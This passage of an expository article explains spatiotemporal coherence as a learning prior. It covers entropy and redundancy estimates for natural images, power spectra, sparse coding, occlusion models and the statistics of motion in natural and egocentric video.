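# Spatiotemporal coherence as a prior: why natural sequences are predictable and how that shapes learning

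## What the assumption says

Spatiotemporal coherence is the tendency of signals from the world to vary little between neighbouring places and moments. In a photograph of a kitchen, the point beside a white point on the fridge is nearly always white too. In a film of that kitchen, each frame nearly always shows the fridge in the same spot as the frame before. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers study this regularity because a brain or a learning program can rely on it before seeing any particular picture.

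This regularity rules out most possible images and sequences. *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception* (Attneave, 1954) assumes the human retina has four million cones, each either firing or not, which makes about 10 to the power 1,200,000 possible patterns. Almost all of them would look like television static. *Thinking Required* (Rocki, 2015) extends the argument to sequences. Someone looking at a giraffe will most likely see a giraffe a moment later, so they can exclude trains from their prediction.

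Such an expectation is a prior, which is what a learner considers likely before it sees the data. A visitor to an unfamiliar town who expects tomorrow's temperature to be close to today's is using one. Inductive bias is the wider term for anything in a learner's architecture, objective or data handling that makes it prefer some solutions over others. For example, a network whose units each receive only a small patch of the image learns local patterns more easily than scattered ones. Every learner needs some such preference. Rocki points to the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that every general-purpose method performs badly on some kind of data, so a useful learner has to make assumptions about the kind of world it is in.

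### Four versions of the assumption

Researchers often state the spatiotemporal coherence assumption in a single sentence, which can mean at least four things: neighbouring pixels are alike, the causes behind the pixels change slowly, few causes change at once, or the future is predictable from the past. Each can hold where another fails, so it matters which one a learning method relies on.

Pixel similarity is the easiest version to demonstrate. Attneave divided a simple picture of an ink bottle on a desk into 4,000 cells of three colours and had six people guess the cells one after another. They made between 13 and 26 errors, where blind guessing would have produced about 4,000. Two airmen also filled in a grid of 19,600 black or white cells from a table of random numbers, so that no cell helps predict the next. Yet a printed copy of that grid lying on a table does not change, and anyone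 who has memorised it can predict every later glimpse, so the other three versions hold even though pixel similarity fails. The opposite happens in a slideshow of unrelated holiday photographs, where neighbouring pixels are similar within each picture but nothing carries over to the next.

The claim about slow causes is a claim about latent variables, which are unobserved causes of the data, such as an object's position, or learned stand-ins for them. In a video of a moving object, according to Srivastava's *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations using Videos* (2015), the object's identity stays constant, its pose varies slowly and smoothly, and the value at a single pixel varies much faster, especially with a cluttered background or a moving camera. Human vision is an extreme case. The eyes jump about three times a second, as Rocki notes, and every jump puts a new image on the retina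 while the room stays the same. So the causes can change slowly even when the pixels change quickly. The main premise of *Unsupervised Learning of Spatiotemporally Coherent Metrics* (2014), a paper on learning from natural video, is that neighbours in time are probably also neighbours in the space of latent variables.

Change is sparse when most latent variables stay almost still and a few jump. In a chess game filmed at one frame per move, usually only one piece moves between frames, but it may cross the whole board, so the change is sparse but not slow. Leaves in a light wind show slow change that isn't sparse, because thousands of them shift a little at the same time. The number of changed pixels is a poor guide to sparsity, because flipping a light switch changes one latent variable but alters every pixel in the picture.

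*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) describes two penalties that a learner can place on change from one moment to the next. Penalising the squared change in each variable encourages slow change, and penalising the absolute change encourages sparse change. If ten variables each move by 1, both penalties total 10. If one variable moves by 10 and the other nine stay put, the absolute penalty is still 10, but the squared penalty is 100. The squared penalty therefore favours small changes in many variables over a large jump in one, while the absolute penalty fits a world in which the change is exactly zero most of the time. Bengio and colleagues thought sparse change made intuitive sense for real-life factors. They also expected different factors to have different time scales, which could help a learner tell them apart.

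Predictability is also different from slowness. A ball that crosses the screen at 200 pixels per frame on a known path is fast, but its next position is certain. A speck of dust in still air moves very little, and its history gives almost no clue to the direction of its next step. We can still roughly predict the speck's position because it will be near where it was, so slowness and predictability overlap. For a parked car, they are much the same.

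This overlap probably explains why the literature treats slow change and predictable change as one idea. In their 2012 review, Bengio and colleagues described temporal and spatial coherence as the tendency of nearby observations to share a category or differ by a small move. In the same entry in *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), Bengio wrote that nearby observations "tend to be easily predictable from each other". A ball in flight fits the later description, but it can move too far between observations to fit the earlier one. Srivastava explicitly treats predictable change as a generalisation of slow change. Neuroscience has also kept separate names for the two ideas. *Predictive Coding and the Slowness Principle* (2008) starts from predictive coding and slowness as separate principles and uses information theory to relate them.

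### What a speed limit is worth

Information theory puts numbers on predictability. The entropy of an unknown quantity is the average uncertainty about it, measured in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. When N outcomes are equally likely, the formula reduces to log₂ N.

An object that is equally likely to be at any pixel of a 1920 by 1080 screen has 2,073,600 possible positions, so the entropy of its position is log₂ 2,073,600, or about 21 bits. If the object moves at most 10 pixels per frame and its current position is known, its next position must be at a horizontal distance a and a vertical distance b from the current one, with a² + b² ≤ 100. There are 317 grid points that meet this condition, including the current position.

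The uncertainty that remains about one quantity once another is known is the conditional entropy. For the object's next position given its current one, it is log₂ 317, or about 8.3 bits, if all 317 points are equally likely. The difference between the two figures is the mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) ≈ 21.0 − 8.3 = 12.7 bits

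So the speed limit alone saves about 12.7 bits per frame. It cuts the candidates by a factor of roughly 6,500, with no knowledge of what the object is or where it is heading. (Near the edge of the screen fewer than 317 points are available, and the saving is slightly larger.)

The limit does not have to be tight. Doubling it to 20 pixels leaves 1,257 positions, or 10.3 bits, which reduces the saving by only two bits. Knowing how the object usually behaves helps more. If it stays still half the time and otherwise lands on any of the remaining 316 points with equal chance, the conditional entropy falls from 8.3 bits to about 5.2. For the ball on its known path, the conditional entropy is zero, even though the ball exceeds the speed limit in every frame. Mutual information depends on how well one position determines the next, not on the distance between them.

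### Getting from pixels to causes

The example assumes that the object's position is already known. A camera provides only pixels, so a learning system has to work out the position, or something equivalent, itself. It does this with an encoder, which turns an image or clip into a representation, the list of numbers that the model uses in place of its input. An encoder might turn a two-million-pixel frame showing a ball into the representation (412, 96), the ball's coordinates.

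Coherence lets the encoder learn from unlabelled data. Two frames of a turning head may differ at thousands of pixels, so a method that compares pixels would treat them as very different. But they were taken a thirtieth of a second apart, which is good evidence that they show the same head. This is why, as Srivastava argues, an ordered sequence of images contains more information than the same images shuffled. Coherence also differs from the more familiar smoothness prior, which only requires similar inputs to receive similar outputs, because it can use time order to link inputs that look different.

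The obvious training objective is to keep the representation from changing much. *Unsupervised state representation learning with robotic priors* (2017), a benchmark for robot learning, has it in its simplest form, as the average squared change in the estimated state ŝ:

L = E[ ‖ŝ(t+1) − ŝ(t)‖² ]

An encoder that outputs (0, 0) for every frame achieves a loss of exactly zero on this objective, but its features are useless. This failure, in which every input gets the same representation, is called collapse. To prevent it, a method must also make the features informative, and much of the variety among methods comes from how they do this.

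One remedy is a contrastive loss, a training objective that pulls matched pairs of representations together and pushes unmatched pairs apart. For instance, it might pull together two successive frames of a dog and push them away from a frame of a bus. Another remedy, which Srivastava traces to work by Stone and Bray in 1995, is to require an output that varies little over short periods and a lot over long ones, which rules out a constant output. The robot benchmark adds a rule that two states should not be close together in the representation if the same action leads to different rewards in them. All of these add information about which things should differ, which coherence does not supply.

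### Why the world behaves this way

Srivastava attributes coherence to our living in "a low energy, low temperature physical system with localized, embodied objects". In such a system, things change locally and slowly, if at all. Wyatte (2018) also starts from physics in *What happens next and when "next" happens*, a thesis on prediction in the brain, observing that objects move predictably and that their features and identity remain stable.

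Natural sequences are predictable mostly because of three physical facts. First, objects persist. They are unlikely to change or disappear completely from one moment to the next, in the words of *Predictive Coding and the Slowness Principle*, and this makes identity the slowest variable. Second, objects take up connected regions of space, and third, their surfaces are often of one material. These last two facts explain much of the similarity between neighbouring pixels.

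Motion is smooth because of inertia. A body keeps its velocity unless a force acts on it, and an ordinary force takes time to change that velocity by much. For a ball in free fall filmed at 30 frames per second, gravity adds about 1.1 centimetres to the distance covered in each successive frame. Someone who predicts the next position from the last two by assuming constant velocity will be wrong by that amount however fast the ball is going, which is why a fast object can be so predictable.

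Most everyday forces are local, so few causes change at once. A hand moves the cup it touches but not the plates nearby. An earthquake is an exception because it moves everything in the room. People and animals also move under their own power and can change course for reasons that a camera doesn't record. Film edits aren't bound by these physical constraints. A cut replaces the whole scene between two frames, so edited video is less coherent than the world it shows.

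### Where the idea comes from

Mach, Pearson and Helmholtz had all written about the statistics of sensation before 1950, but the modern work starts with information theory. Attneave observed that sensory events depend heavily on one another in both space and time, and held that this amounts to saying the world is lawful. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) proposed that relays in the nervous system recode their input to reduce its redundancy while losing little information. Redundancy here is the share of a signal's maximum possible entropy that its regularities remove. In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) judged that his earlier proposal had put too much weight on compression. He now thought that redundancy mattered because it is a source of knowledge about the environment, and that an animal needs to recognise it more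 than to remove it. Meanwhile the idea had reached artificial neural networks. In *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (1989), Hinton suggested making part of a network's internal code change as slowly as possible, by setting each unit's target to its own state for the previous input. He thought this sensible where the "underlying parameters change more slowly than the input vectors themselves", and he listed prediction of the next item in a sequence as a separate technique. In *Learning Invariance from Transformation Sequences*, Földiák (1991) then showed a network sequences of shifting patterns, from which it learned to respond to a pattern regardless of its position. In 1992 Becker and Hinton gave each of several modules a different, adjacent patch of an image and trained them to produce outputs with high mutual information. The modules learned to extract depth, the property the patches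 had in common. Bengio and colleagues credit that work for the coherence prior in their list of general assumptions for learning, which also includes smoothness, sparsity and several others. *About Time* (2024), a survey of how machines recognise actions in video, draws on this list and still treats temporal and spatial coherence as a property for future training objectives to pursue.

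## Redundancy and sparseness in still images

Attneave's picture of an ink bottle had only three colours, which made it unusually easy to guess. Kersten (1987), in *Predictability and Redundancy of Natural Images*, tried a similar task on eight more realistic pictures, each 128 by 128 pixels with 16 possible grey levels. Observers guessed the grey level of each missing pixel until they got it right.

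In 1951, Claude Shannon devised a way to estimate the entropy of English text from such guesses. Suppose an observer needs one guess 70% of the time, two guesses 15%, three guesses 10% and four guesses 5%. The entropy of those guess counts is about 1.3 bits. The entropy of the grey level can't be higher than that, because an identical observer given only the counts could work out every grey level. With 16 equally likely grey levels and no help from the rest of the picture, the entropy would be log₂ 16, or 4 bits.

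Kersten's redundancy estimates ranged from 46% for a complicated picture of foliage to 74% for a face. *The statistics of natural images* (Ruderman, 1994) gives the overall figure as 65%, which leaves about 1.4 bits per pixel. Shannon's figure for English is a little higher, at 75%.

A 128 by 128 picture has 16,384 pixels. At 4 bits per pixel, it holds 65,536 bits, enough for about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ different pictures. If natural pictures need only 1.4 bits per pixel, about 22,938 bits are enough to specify one, which allows 10⁶⁹⁰⁵ of them. On this estimate, at most one possible picture in 10¹²⁸²³ is natural. The count depends heavily on the subject. The 46% redundancy of foliage would allow about 10¹⁰⁶⁵³ pictures, while the 74% redundancy of the face would allow only about 10⁵¹²⁹.

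The true number of pictures could be above this upper limit of 10⁶⁹⁰⁵, because the observers could see pixels on every side of the gap. If two pixels always match, each is certain once the other is known, so the guessing method gives zero bits for both, yet the pair can still take 16 values. To count whole pictures, an observer would have to guess each pixel from only the ones before it, which is harder.

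Observers needed surprisingly little knowledge of leaves or faces to guess missing pixels. When a picture was almost complete, a nearest-neighbour predictor, which estimates a pixel from the closest ones, matched their performance, but it did not match them on noisy pictures. Ruderman found similar diminishing returns from using more neighbours in photographs of woodland. Predicting a pixel from the one above or below it left a typical error of nearly 70% of the pixel's normal variation. Using all eight neighbours cut this to about 50%, and adding the next ring of pixels reduced it only to 45%.

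### Estimates from compression and probability models

Lossless compression gives a more recent estimate, since a program that restores every pixel exactly can't, on average, use fewer bits than the entropy. It also avoids the problem with Kersten's count, because the program predicts each value only from values it has already decoded. Ali (2026, *FMT*) compared such programs on 24 colour photographs, and Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026, *Entropy Is Invariant, Codelength Is Not*) tested the older PNG format on the same set. Each colour value takes 8 bits uncompressed.

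| Method | Bits per colour value | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| PNG | 4.48 | 44.0% |
| Mean of four neighbours, with fixed histograms for the corrections | 3.19 | 60.2% |
| JPEG XL, a modern image format | 2.89 | 63.9% |
| Best neural network, adjusted to each photo | 2.52 | 68.5% |

Averaging four neighbouring pixels achieves most of the gain in prediction that more complex methods do, much as it did for Kersten. On another set of photographs, even a predictor built on a large language model, which took minutes per image, needed 2.29 bits, compared with 2.46 for the best of the other methods Ali lists.

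File sizes overstate the entropy by an unknown amount. Li and colleagues separate the parts for a program that first sends a small version B of the image X and then the corrections to it. The expected length of the corrections is:

J = H(X | B) + ε_group + ε_fit

The term ε_group is the extra bits used by predicting several values at once as though they were independent, and ε_fit is the extra bits due to imperfect probabilities. On 256 test images, transforming the colours reversibly and storing differences from the small version reduced the files from 2.79 to 2.55 bits per value. Reversible changes leave the entropy unchanged, so the whole saving came from easier prediction. Because neither term can be negative, the true redundancy is at least as high as the table's percentages. The method in *New Estimate for the Redundancy of Natural Images*, which measures how much information a growing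 neighbourhood of earlier pixels gives about the next one, also yields only a lower bound.

*Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) describes a neural network trained to assign a probability to any greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels. On photographs from ImageNet, a large research collection, it gave an average of 4.20 bits per pixel, out of a maximum of 8. That corresponds to about 10⁵¹⁸⁰ natural images among 10⁹⁸⁶⁰ possible ones. The redundancy is 47%, well below Kersten's 65%, although regularities save more bits per pixel here (3.8) than in Kersten's pictures (2.6). The percentage is lower because finer grey levels raise the maximum but also record faint variation that cannot be predicted from neighbouring pixels.

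For colour images of the same size, the model in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) reached 2.99 bits per colour value. Guth and colleagues caution that details such as the method of shrinking the photographs can change these figures by half a bit or more. Their own estimate seems stable, since two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 images assigned nearly the same probability to each image. Both networks could still share the same bias.

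Natural images also differ enormously in probability. The most probable image in the ImageNet test set was about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as the least. The most probable images usually showed a small object on a blank background, and the least probable were full of dense texture. Images with blank backgrounds don't dominate the set because there are vastly more possible textured images.

### The power spectrum

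The power spectrum describes how the similarity between pixels falls off with distance. Any image is a sum of sine-wave gratings, each with a spatial frequency (the number of cycles per degree of the visual field), an amplitude and a phase (the position of its crests). Low frequencies carry the broad areas of light and dark, while high frequencies carry the fine detail. The power at a frequency is its squared amplitude, averaged over many images.

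Deriugin reported in 1957 that the power in television pictures follows a simple law, and Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, was among those who rediscovered it. Ruderman measured it in woodland in New Jersey with two lenses, one wide and one long:

S(f) = A / f^(2 − η), with η ≈ 0.19

The law held over a nearly 300-fold range of frequencies. Doubling the frequency divided the power by about 3.5, whereas an exact 1/f² law would divide it by 4. Power fell more steeply in beach photographs, with η at about −0.3, so 1/f² is an approximation and the exponent varies with the scenery.

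An exact 1/f² law has a special property. The total power between a frequency f and twice that frequency is

∫ (A / k²) · 2πk dk = 2πA ln 2, from k = f to k = 2f

where the factor 2πk counts the gratings of frequency k in all orientations. The answer doesn't contain f. Coarse structure and fine structure contribute equally to the contrast, and the spectrum looks the same after zooming in or out. This is scale invariance. In television static, by contrast, each doubling of frequency contains four times as much power as the one before, so nearly all the contrast is in the finest detail.

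The spectrum leaves out the phases, however, and they matter a great deal. A row of pixels that alternates between a dark stripe and a light one is a sum of waves:

sin x + (1/3) sin 3x + (1/5) sin 5x + ...

A sharp edge can be built from sine waves whose power falls as 1/f², like that of natural images, if all the waves rise through zero at the same point. Shifting each wave sideways by a random amount leaves the power spectrum unchanged but turns the edge into gentle lumps. Doing this to a photograph of a forest produces something like cloud, with no trunks or leaves. The spectrum captures only the correlations between pairs of pixels at each separation, while an edge depends on the arrangement of many pixels at once.

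### Edges and heavy tails

A small filter picks up structure that the spectrum does not capture. It multiplies each of a few neighbouring pixels by a weight and adds the results. The simplest filter subtracts one pixel from the next, which gives almost zero on a plain wall and a large number where the wall meets a dark doorway.

Ruderman applied a two-by-two-pixel filter to the woodland photographs. The outputs had a sharp peak at zero and tails that fell off exponentially over a 10,000-fold drop in probability, whereas an image with random phases would have given a bell curve. Values more than four standard deviations from the mean are about 55 times as common in a two-sided exponential distribution as in a bell curve. Every local filter of this kind that Ruderman tried gave a heavy-tailed distribution like this one.

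The effect persists when pixels are averaged in blocks. If pixels were independent, the averages of 32-by-32 blocks would vary 32 times less than single pixels and follow a bell curve. In the woodland images, the variation only halved and the distribution kept its shape. The histogram of brightness gradients also looked the same for blocks from 1 to 32 pixels wide, with many more nearly flat and very steep gradients than a bell-curve model would produce.

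Burr and Morrone attributed the heavy tails to edges. Ruderman suggested that a photograph mixes calm and busy regions, much as music alternates between quiet and loud passages. A patchwork of noise with different contrasts would have heavy tails without any edges, so we can't tell from the tails alone which explanation is right. In ordinary scenes the explanations mostly coincide, since a busy region usually has many edges.

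### Sparse coding

If a filter's output is nearly zero in most places, a well-chosen set of filters could describe a picture with only a few large numbers. In such a description, called a sparse code, only a few of the many available elements are active at once. Field had argued that how efficient an image code is depends on the kind of images it represents. In 1996, Olshausen and Field had a program learn the elements from natural images (*Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*).

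The program describes a small patch I as a weighted sum of elements φᵢ, which together form a dictionary. It looks for coefficients aᵢ and elements that minimise

E = Σₓ [ I(x) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x) ]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over the pixels x of the patch. The second term penalizes active coefficients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One choice for S is the absolute value, the same penalty that Bengio and colleagues later described to encourage sparse change over time. Without the first term, the best solution would set every coefficient to zero.

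Suppose a patch contains one edge of strength 10. A dictionary that includes this edge needs a single coefficient of 10. Another dictionary, with four perpendicular elements that each capture part of the edge, might need four coefficients of 5. The squared coefficients add up to 100 in both cases, so a squared penalty is the same for both dictionaries. The absolute values add up to 10 for the first dictionary and 20 for the second, so an absolute-value penalty favors the first.

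Learning alternates between updating the coefficients and updating the dictionary. The program first holds the dictionary fixed and finds the best coefficients for each patch. For a single element of length 1 and the absolute penalty, the best coefficient is the element's match with the patch, moved towards zero by λ/2, or exactly zero if the match is already within λ/2 of zero. With λ = 2, a match of 10 becomes 9 and a match of 0.8 becomes 0. When elements overlap, the best coefficient for one depends on the others. Plain filters at 38 and 45 degrees would both respond strongly to a line at 40 degrees, but here the 38-degree element gets a large coefficient and the 45-degree element a small one, because the first already accounts for most of the line.

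The program then holds the coefficients fixed and adjusts each element:

Δφᵢ ∝ average of aᵢ × (I − reconstruction)

An element therefore changes only on patches where it was active, and it moves towards the part of the patch that the reconstruction missed. The program also has to control the length of the elements. Otherwise they could grow while the coefficients shrank, which would reduce the penalty without making the code sparser. The program then repeats both steps on new patches.

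Olshausen and Field filtered the photographs to flatten their spectrum, then trained 192 elements on patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The elements began as random patterns, and most became short striped bars, each confined to part of the patch, with one orientation and a limited range of spatial frequencies. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to patterns with the same three properties.

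This result depends on the phases. In a random-phase image with a flattened spectrum, the outputs of every filter of a given length follow the same bell curve, so the program cannot find a set of perpendicular elements that is sparser than any other. Guth and colleagues' probability model also supports a link between sparseness and natural images, since it tended to assign higher probability to images with sparser filter outputs, though the relationship was loose.

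### Why pictures have these statistics

Ruderman suggested that scale invariance arises because objects can be at any distance from the viewer. A rough calculation supports this for some scenes. If identical bushes of width R stand scattered over flat ground, the number between distances z and z + dz is proportional to z dz. Each has an apparent size r = R/z. Substituting z = R/r gives a number of bushes proportional to

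(1 / r³) dr

If bushes of the same size are scattered evenly over flat ground, the number with apparent size r falls as 1/r³. Each covers an area of the image proportional to r², so bushes between one apparent size and double that size would cover the same total area at every scale. This matches the equal contrast at every scale in a 1/f² spectrum. Objects scattered evenly through a volume, like fish in the sea, would follow 1/r⁴ instead and include too many small ones, so distance alone doesn't fully explain the spectrum.

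The other proposed ingredient is occlusion, in which near objects hide far ones. In 1968 the mathematician Georges Matheron introduced the dead-leaves model of occlusion, named after leaves piling up on the ground. A program drops opaque discs of random sizes and grey levels at random places until they cover the whole picture. Each new disc hides whatever lies beneath it.

In such a picture, the topmost disc that covers either of two points determines whether their grey levels are related. If it covers both, they have the same grey level, and if it covers only one, their grey levels are unrelated. The correlation between the points is therefore the rate of discs that cover both divided by the rate of discs that cover at least one.

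Suppose the discs range from 1 to 1,024 pixels across (ten doublings) and follow the 1/r³ law. A disc counts as covering two points if it is wider than the distance between them. For points 32 pixels apart, five of the ten doublings qualify, and the correlation is 5 / (10 + 10 − 5), or one third. At 4 pixels it is two thirds, and at 256 it is one ninth. The correlation falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of distance, which in two dimensions corresponds to a spectrum of roughly 1/f². This spectrum depends on the range of disc sizes. If every disc had the same size, the correlation would vanish beyond one disc's width, and the power would fall more like 1/f³ at high frequencies.

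Adding together the grey levels of transparent discs of the same sizes can produce a similar spectrum without occlusion. But each pixel would then be the sum of many independent contributions, so its values would roughly follow a bell curve. With opaque discs, a small filter gives exactly zero inside a disc and often a large value at its border, which produces the peak and the heavy tails.

*Occlusion Models for Natural Images* (Lee, Mumford and Huang, 2001) compared a scale-invariant version of the model with two large collections of photographs. The model came close to matching the photographs' distributions of filter outputs at different scales and the joint statistics of their pixel pairs. It needed a minimum disc size, because the picture turns into noise if the discs can be arbitrarily small. The model also leaves out the texture and shading of real surfaces, and it places discs independently,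 whereas real objects can be connected, as a branch is to a trunk. Its statistics are the same in every direction, but Ruderman's woodland photographs had extra power along the horizontal and vertical.

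## How natural scenes change from one frame to the next

In two film frames a thirtieth of a second apart, most pixels have nearly the same brightness. In the mid-1990s, Dawei Dong and Joseph Atick measured how far this similarity extends in space and time. They analysed 1,049 segments of video, some from films such as *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and some they shot themselves. Dong's *Spatiotemporal Coupling and Scaling of Natural Images and Human Visual Sensitivities* reports that each segment covered 10 by 10 degrees of the visual field at 64 by 64 pixels, and lasted two seconds, or 64 frames.

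The power spectrum of changing natural scenes depends on temporal frequency, w, as well as spatial frequency, f. Temporal frequency is the number of times per second the brightness at a fixed point goes from light to dark and back. A frozen picture has all its power at w = 0. If every frame were independent of the one before, the spectrum would be white in time, meaning the power would be the same at every temporal frequency.

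### From motion to flicker

The spectrum of a moving scene follows from that of a still one. Suppose a grating drifts at a speed of v degrees per second across its own stripes. The number of cycles that pass a fixed point each second is then

w = f v

A grating of 2 cycles per degree that drifts at 3 degrees per second makes each point in the image flicker six times a second. The motion shifts the grating's power from a temporal frequency of zero to 6 Hz without changing the total.

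In a single frame, the power at spatial frequency f is about K/f², where K is a constant. Let P(v) be the distribution of velocities in the film. The power between temporal frequencies w and w + dw comes from velocities between w/f and (w + dw)/f, a range of width dw/f. So

R(f, w) dw = (K / f²) · P(w/f) · (dw / f)

R(f, w) = (K / f³) · P(w/f)

The extra factor of 1/f arises because the same range of velocities spreads a fine grating's power over more temporal frequencies than a coarse grating's.

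If this is right, multiplying the measured power by f³ should leave a quantity that depends only on the velocity w/f. Dong found that the data did fall on a single curve. The curve also matched the velocity distribution that Dong estimated separately from optical flow, the displacement of each part of the picture between frames. This is good evidence that motion, rather than flickering lights or changing shadows, caused most of the change in these films. The distribution was approximately

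P(v) ∝ 1 / (v + v₀)²

On this curve, half of all velocities are below v₀, and the share above any velocity V is v₀/(V + v₀). If v₀ is 1 degree per second, about 9% of velocities exceed 10 degrees per second and 1% exceed 99.

### Why space and time don't separate

Substituting this distribution into the spectrum gives

R(f, w) ∝ 1 / [ f (w + v₀ f)² ]

The sum w + v₀f makes the spectrum inseparable, so it can't be written as a function of f times a function of w. The factor by which power falls when spatial frequency doubles therefore depends on the temporal frequency. With v₀ at 1 degree per second, going from 1 to 2 cycles per degree divides the power by 4.7 at 0.9 Hz, but only by 2.4 at 10 Hz.

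The exception is coarse structure that flickers quickly. When w is much larger than v₀f, the formula reduces to the product of 1/f and 1/w², and v₀ no longer affects its shape. A 1/w² spectrum is that of a random walk, in which the average squared change in brightness doubles when the time between two frames doubles.

Because of this coupling, coarse structure stays predictable for longer than fine detail. At 3 degrees per second, one cycle of a grating at 0.1 cycles per degree takes over three seconds to pass a fixed point, while one cycle at 10 cycles per degree takes a thirtieth of a second. The current frame is therefore a good guide to the broad layout of light and dark many frames later, but a poor guide to the exact position of fine texture unless the viewer also knows how the scene is moving.

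### Where the fast speeds come from

The long tail of P(v) has a simple geometric explanation, which van Hateren (1993), in *Spatiotemporal Contrast Sensitivity of Early Vision*, worked out for an observer moving in a straight line through a world evenly filled with objects. If the observer moves at speed u, an object at distance x to the side crosses the view at an angular speed of v = u/x. Near objects hide far ones, so the chance that the nearest object in a given direction lies between x and x + dx is ρ exp(−ρx) dx, where ρ is the density of objects. Changing variables from distance to speed gives

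P(v) = (ρu / v²) · exp(−ρu / v)

At high speeds the exponential is close to 1, so the expression reduces to about 1/v². To a person walking at 1.5 metres per second, a post 10 metres to the side appears to move at 8.6 degrees per second, and a post 1 metre away at 86 degrees per second. An object must be half as far away to appear to move twice as fast, and only about half as many directions contain an object that close.

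Only the observer moves in this world, walking at a constant speed, yet the speeds in the image have a heavy tail. So a film with many slow image velocities and a few very fast ones doesn't show that objects usually stay still and occasionally jump.

### Tracking objects instead of pixels

Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, came closer to the latent variables by measuring objects. They took object outlines from two existing collections. One covers many kinds of objects in YouTube videos, outlined every sixth of a second. The other covers pedestrians in street video, much of it from a car-mounted camera, outlined about every twentieth of a second on average. For each object, they calculated the centre and area of its outline and how these changed by the next outlined frame.

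This gave 234,652 transitions from YouTube and 82,506 from the street video. The totals overstate the independent evidence because Klindt and colleagues cut each video into several overlapping windows, so they could count the same movement more than once.

They fitted the changes, Δ, with a generalized Laplace distribution:

p(Δ) ∝ exp(−λ |Δ|^α)

λ sets the scale of the changes, and α sets the shape of their distribution. An α of 2 gives a bell curve, and an α of 1 gives the two-sided exponential that Ruderman's filter outputs resembled. Smaller values make the peak sharper and the tails heavier. Klindt and colleagues' proof that a learner can recover the separate causes of a video requires an α below 2, and all six fitted values were well below that.

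| Change in | YouTube | Street video |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Vertical position | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Area | 0.44 | 0.45 |

When α is 0.5, half of all changes are smaller than about a quarter of the standard deviation. About one in 100 is larger than four standard deviations, compared with one in 16,000 for a bell curve. The largest tenth of the changes accounts for 80% of the total squared change, compared with 44% for a bell curve. A learner that penalises squared change would therefore respond mainly to a small number of large changes.

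The measured distributions had even heavier tails than the fitted ones. Kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values contribute, is 3 for a bell curve and about 25 for a distribution with an α of 0.5. The measured distributions had kurtosis between 36 and 76. A few extreme values can raise kurtosis a lot, and some of them may come from errors in the outlines or from objects that moved partly out of view.

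These figures may not describe how a typical object moves, because the distributions pool thousands of objects at different distances. If every pedestrian walked at a constant speed, the many distant ones would contribute tiny changes and the few close ones large changes, so the pooled distribution could have a sharp peak and heavy tails without anyone stopping or starting. Klindt and colleagues note that they measured movement in the flat image and that the street data had no depth information for recovering movement in three dimensions. Separating the two explanations would require examining the changes within each object's track.

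Klindt and colleagues also paired street-video frames that were not adjacent, and α stayed below 1 at every gap they tried.

### Changes that come together

Position and size do not change independently. Klindt and colleagues tested this by shuffling the YouTube transitions, for example pairing the horizontal movement from one clip with the vertical movement from another. Shuffling keeps the distribution of each quantity but destroys any link between them. Large changes in two quantities occurred together more often in the original data than in the shuffled data.

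Because of perspective, some changes in an image unavoidably occur together. A cyclist who approaches the camera usually grows larger in the picture and drifts towards its edge. A jolt to the camera can also shift an object both sideways and vertically.

The data support the claim that individual quantities change sparsely over time much more strongly than the claim that few causes change at once. Each quantity is nearly still most of the time, but that would also be true if all of them jumped together and then stayed still together. Klindt and colleagues also treated each object separately, so their figures don't show how many objects in a scene move at the same moment.

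Whether change is sparse also depends on the choice of variables. The cyclist's distance from the camera might be the only thing changing in three dimensions, while the position and area of the outline both change in the image. A learner that describes the scene by distance could therefore find sparse change where one that uses image coordinates could not.

### Heads and eyes

A film camera usually rests on a support or moves as its operator chooses, whereas people's heads turn constantly while they work and their eyes make rapid jumps called saccades. To separate the effects of head and eye movements, DuTell (2021), in *Spatiotemporal Signal Characteristics and Processing During Natural Vision*, compared three video versions of the same everyday tasks. A 200-frame-per-second camera recorded each task from a mannequin's head and from a helmet on the person doing it. The third version approximated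 the image on the retina by cropping the helmet video to a window that followed the person's gaze. The reported spectra come from one person doing six seated tasks, including reading, chatting and making a sandwich.

The mannequin's view had the same general spectrum as Dong and Atick's films. Head and body movement added power at speeds of around 10 degrees per second, and eye movement added power at around 100 degrees per second. In the gaze-following video, power at high spatial frequencies hardly fell as temporal frequency rose, so for fine detail, the brightness at a fixed point on the retina was almost uncorrelated from one moment to the next.

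The formula for films roughly explains why. At 1 cycle per degree, with v₀ at 1 degree per second, power falls by a factor of 34 between 0.9 and 10 Hz. Raising v₀ to 10 degrees per second reduces that factor to 3.4. The spectrum is roughly flat until the temporal frequency w approaches v₀f, so the flat part extends to higher temporal frequencies as the spatial frequency f increases, which matches what DuTell found.

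DuTell tried to measure separability with an index of how well the product of one spatial curve and one temporal curve could reproduce the spectrum. The index exceeded 0.99 for all three viewpoints, although the plotted curves had visibly different slopes. DuTell trusted the plots, which seems right because DuTell calculated the index from the logarithm of the power. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, so the index no longer tests for a product. Without the logarithm, the index was still about 0.99, but the very high power at the lowest frequencies can dominate that result.

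### How much of the flattening comes from the eyes

Later recordings give conflicting evidence on whether head movement alone flattens the spectrum. In *Statistics of egocentric video during everyday tasks*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed a very large set of videos from lightweight camera glasses that people wore while gardening, cooking and playing sports. Without correction for gaze, the spectrum was nearly white in time at medium and high spatial frequencies.

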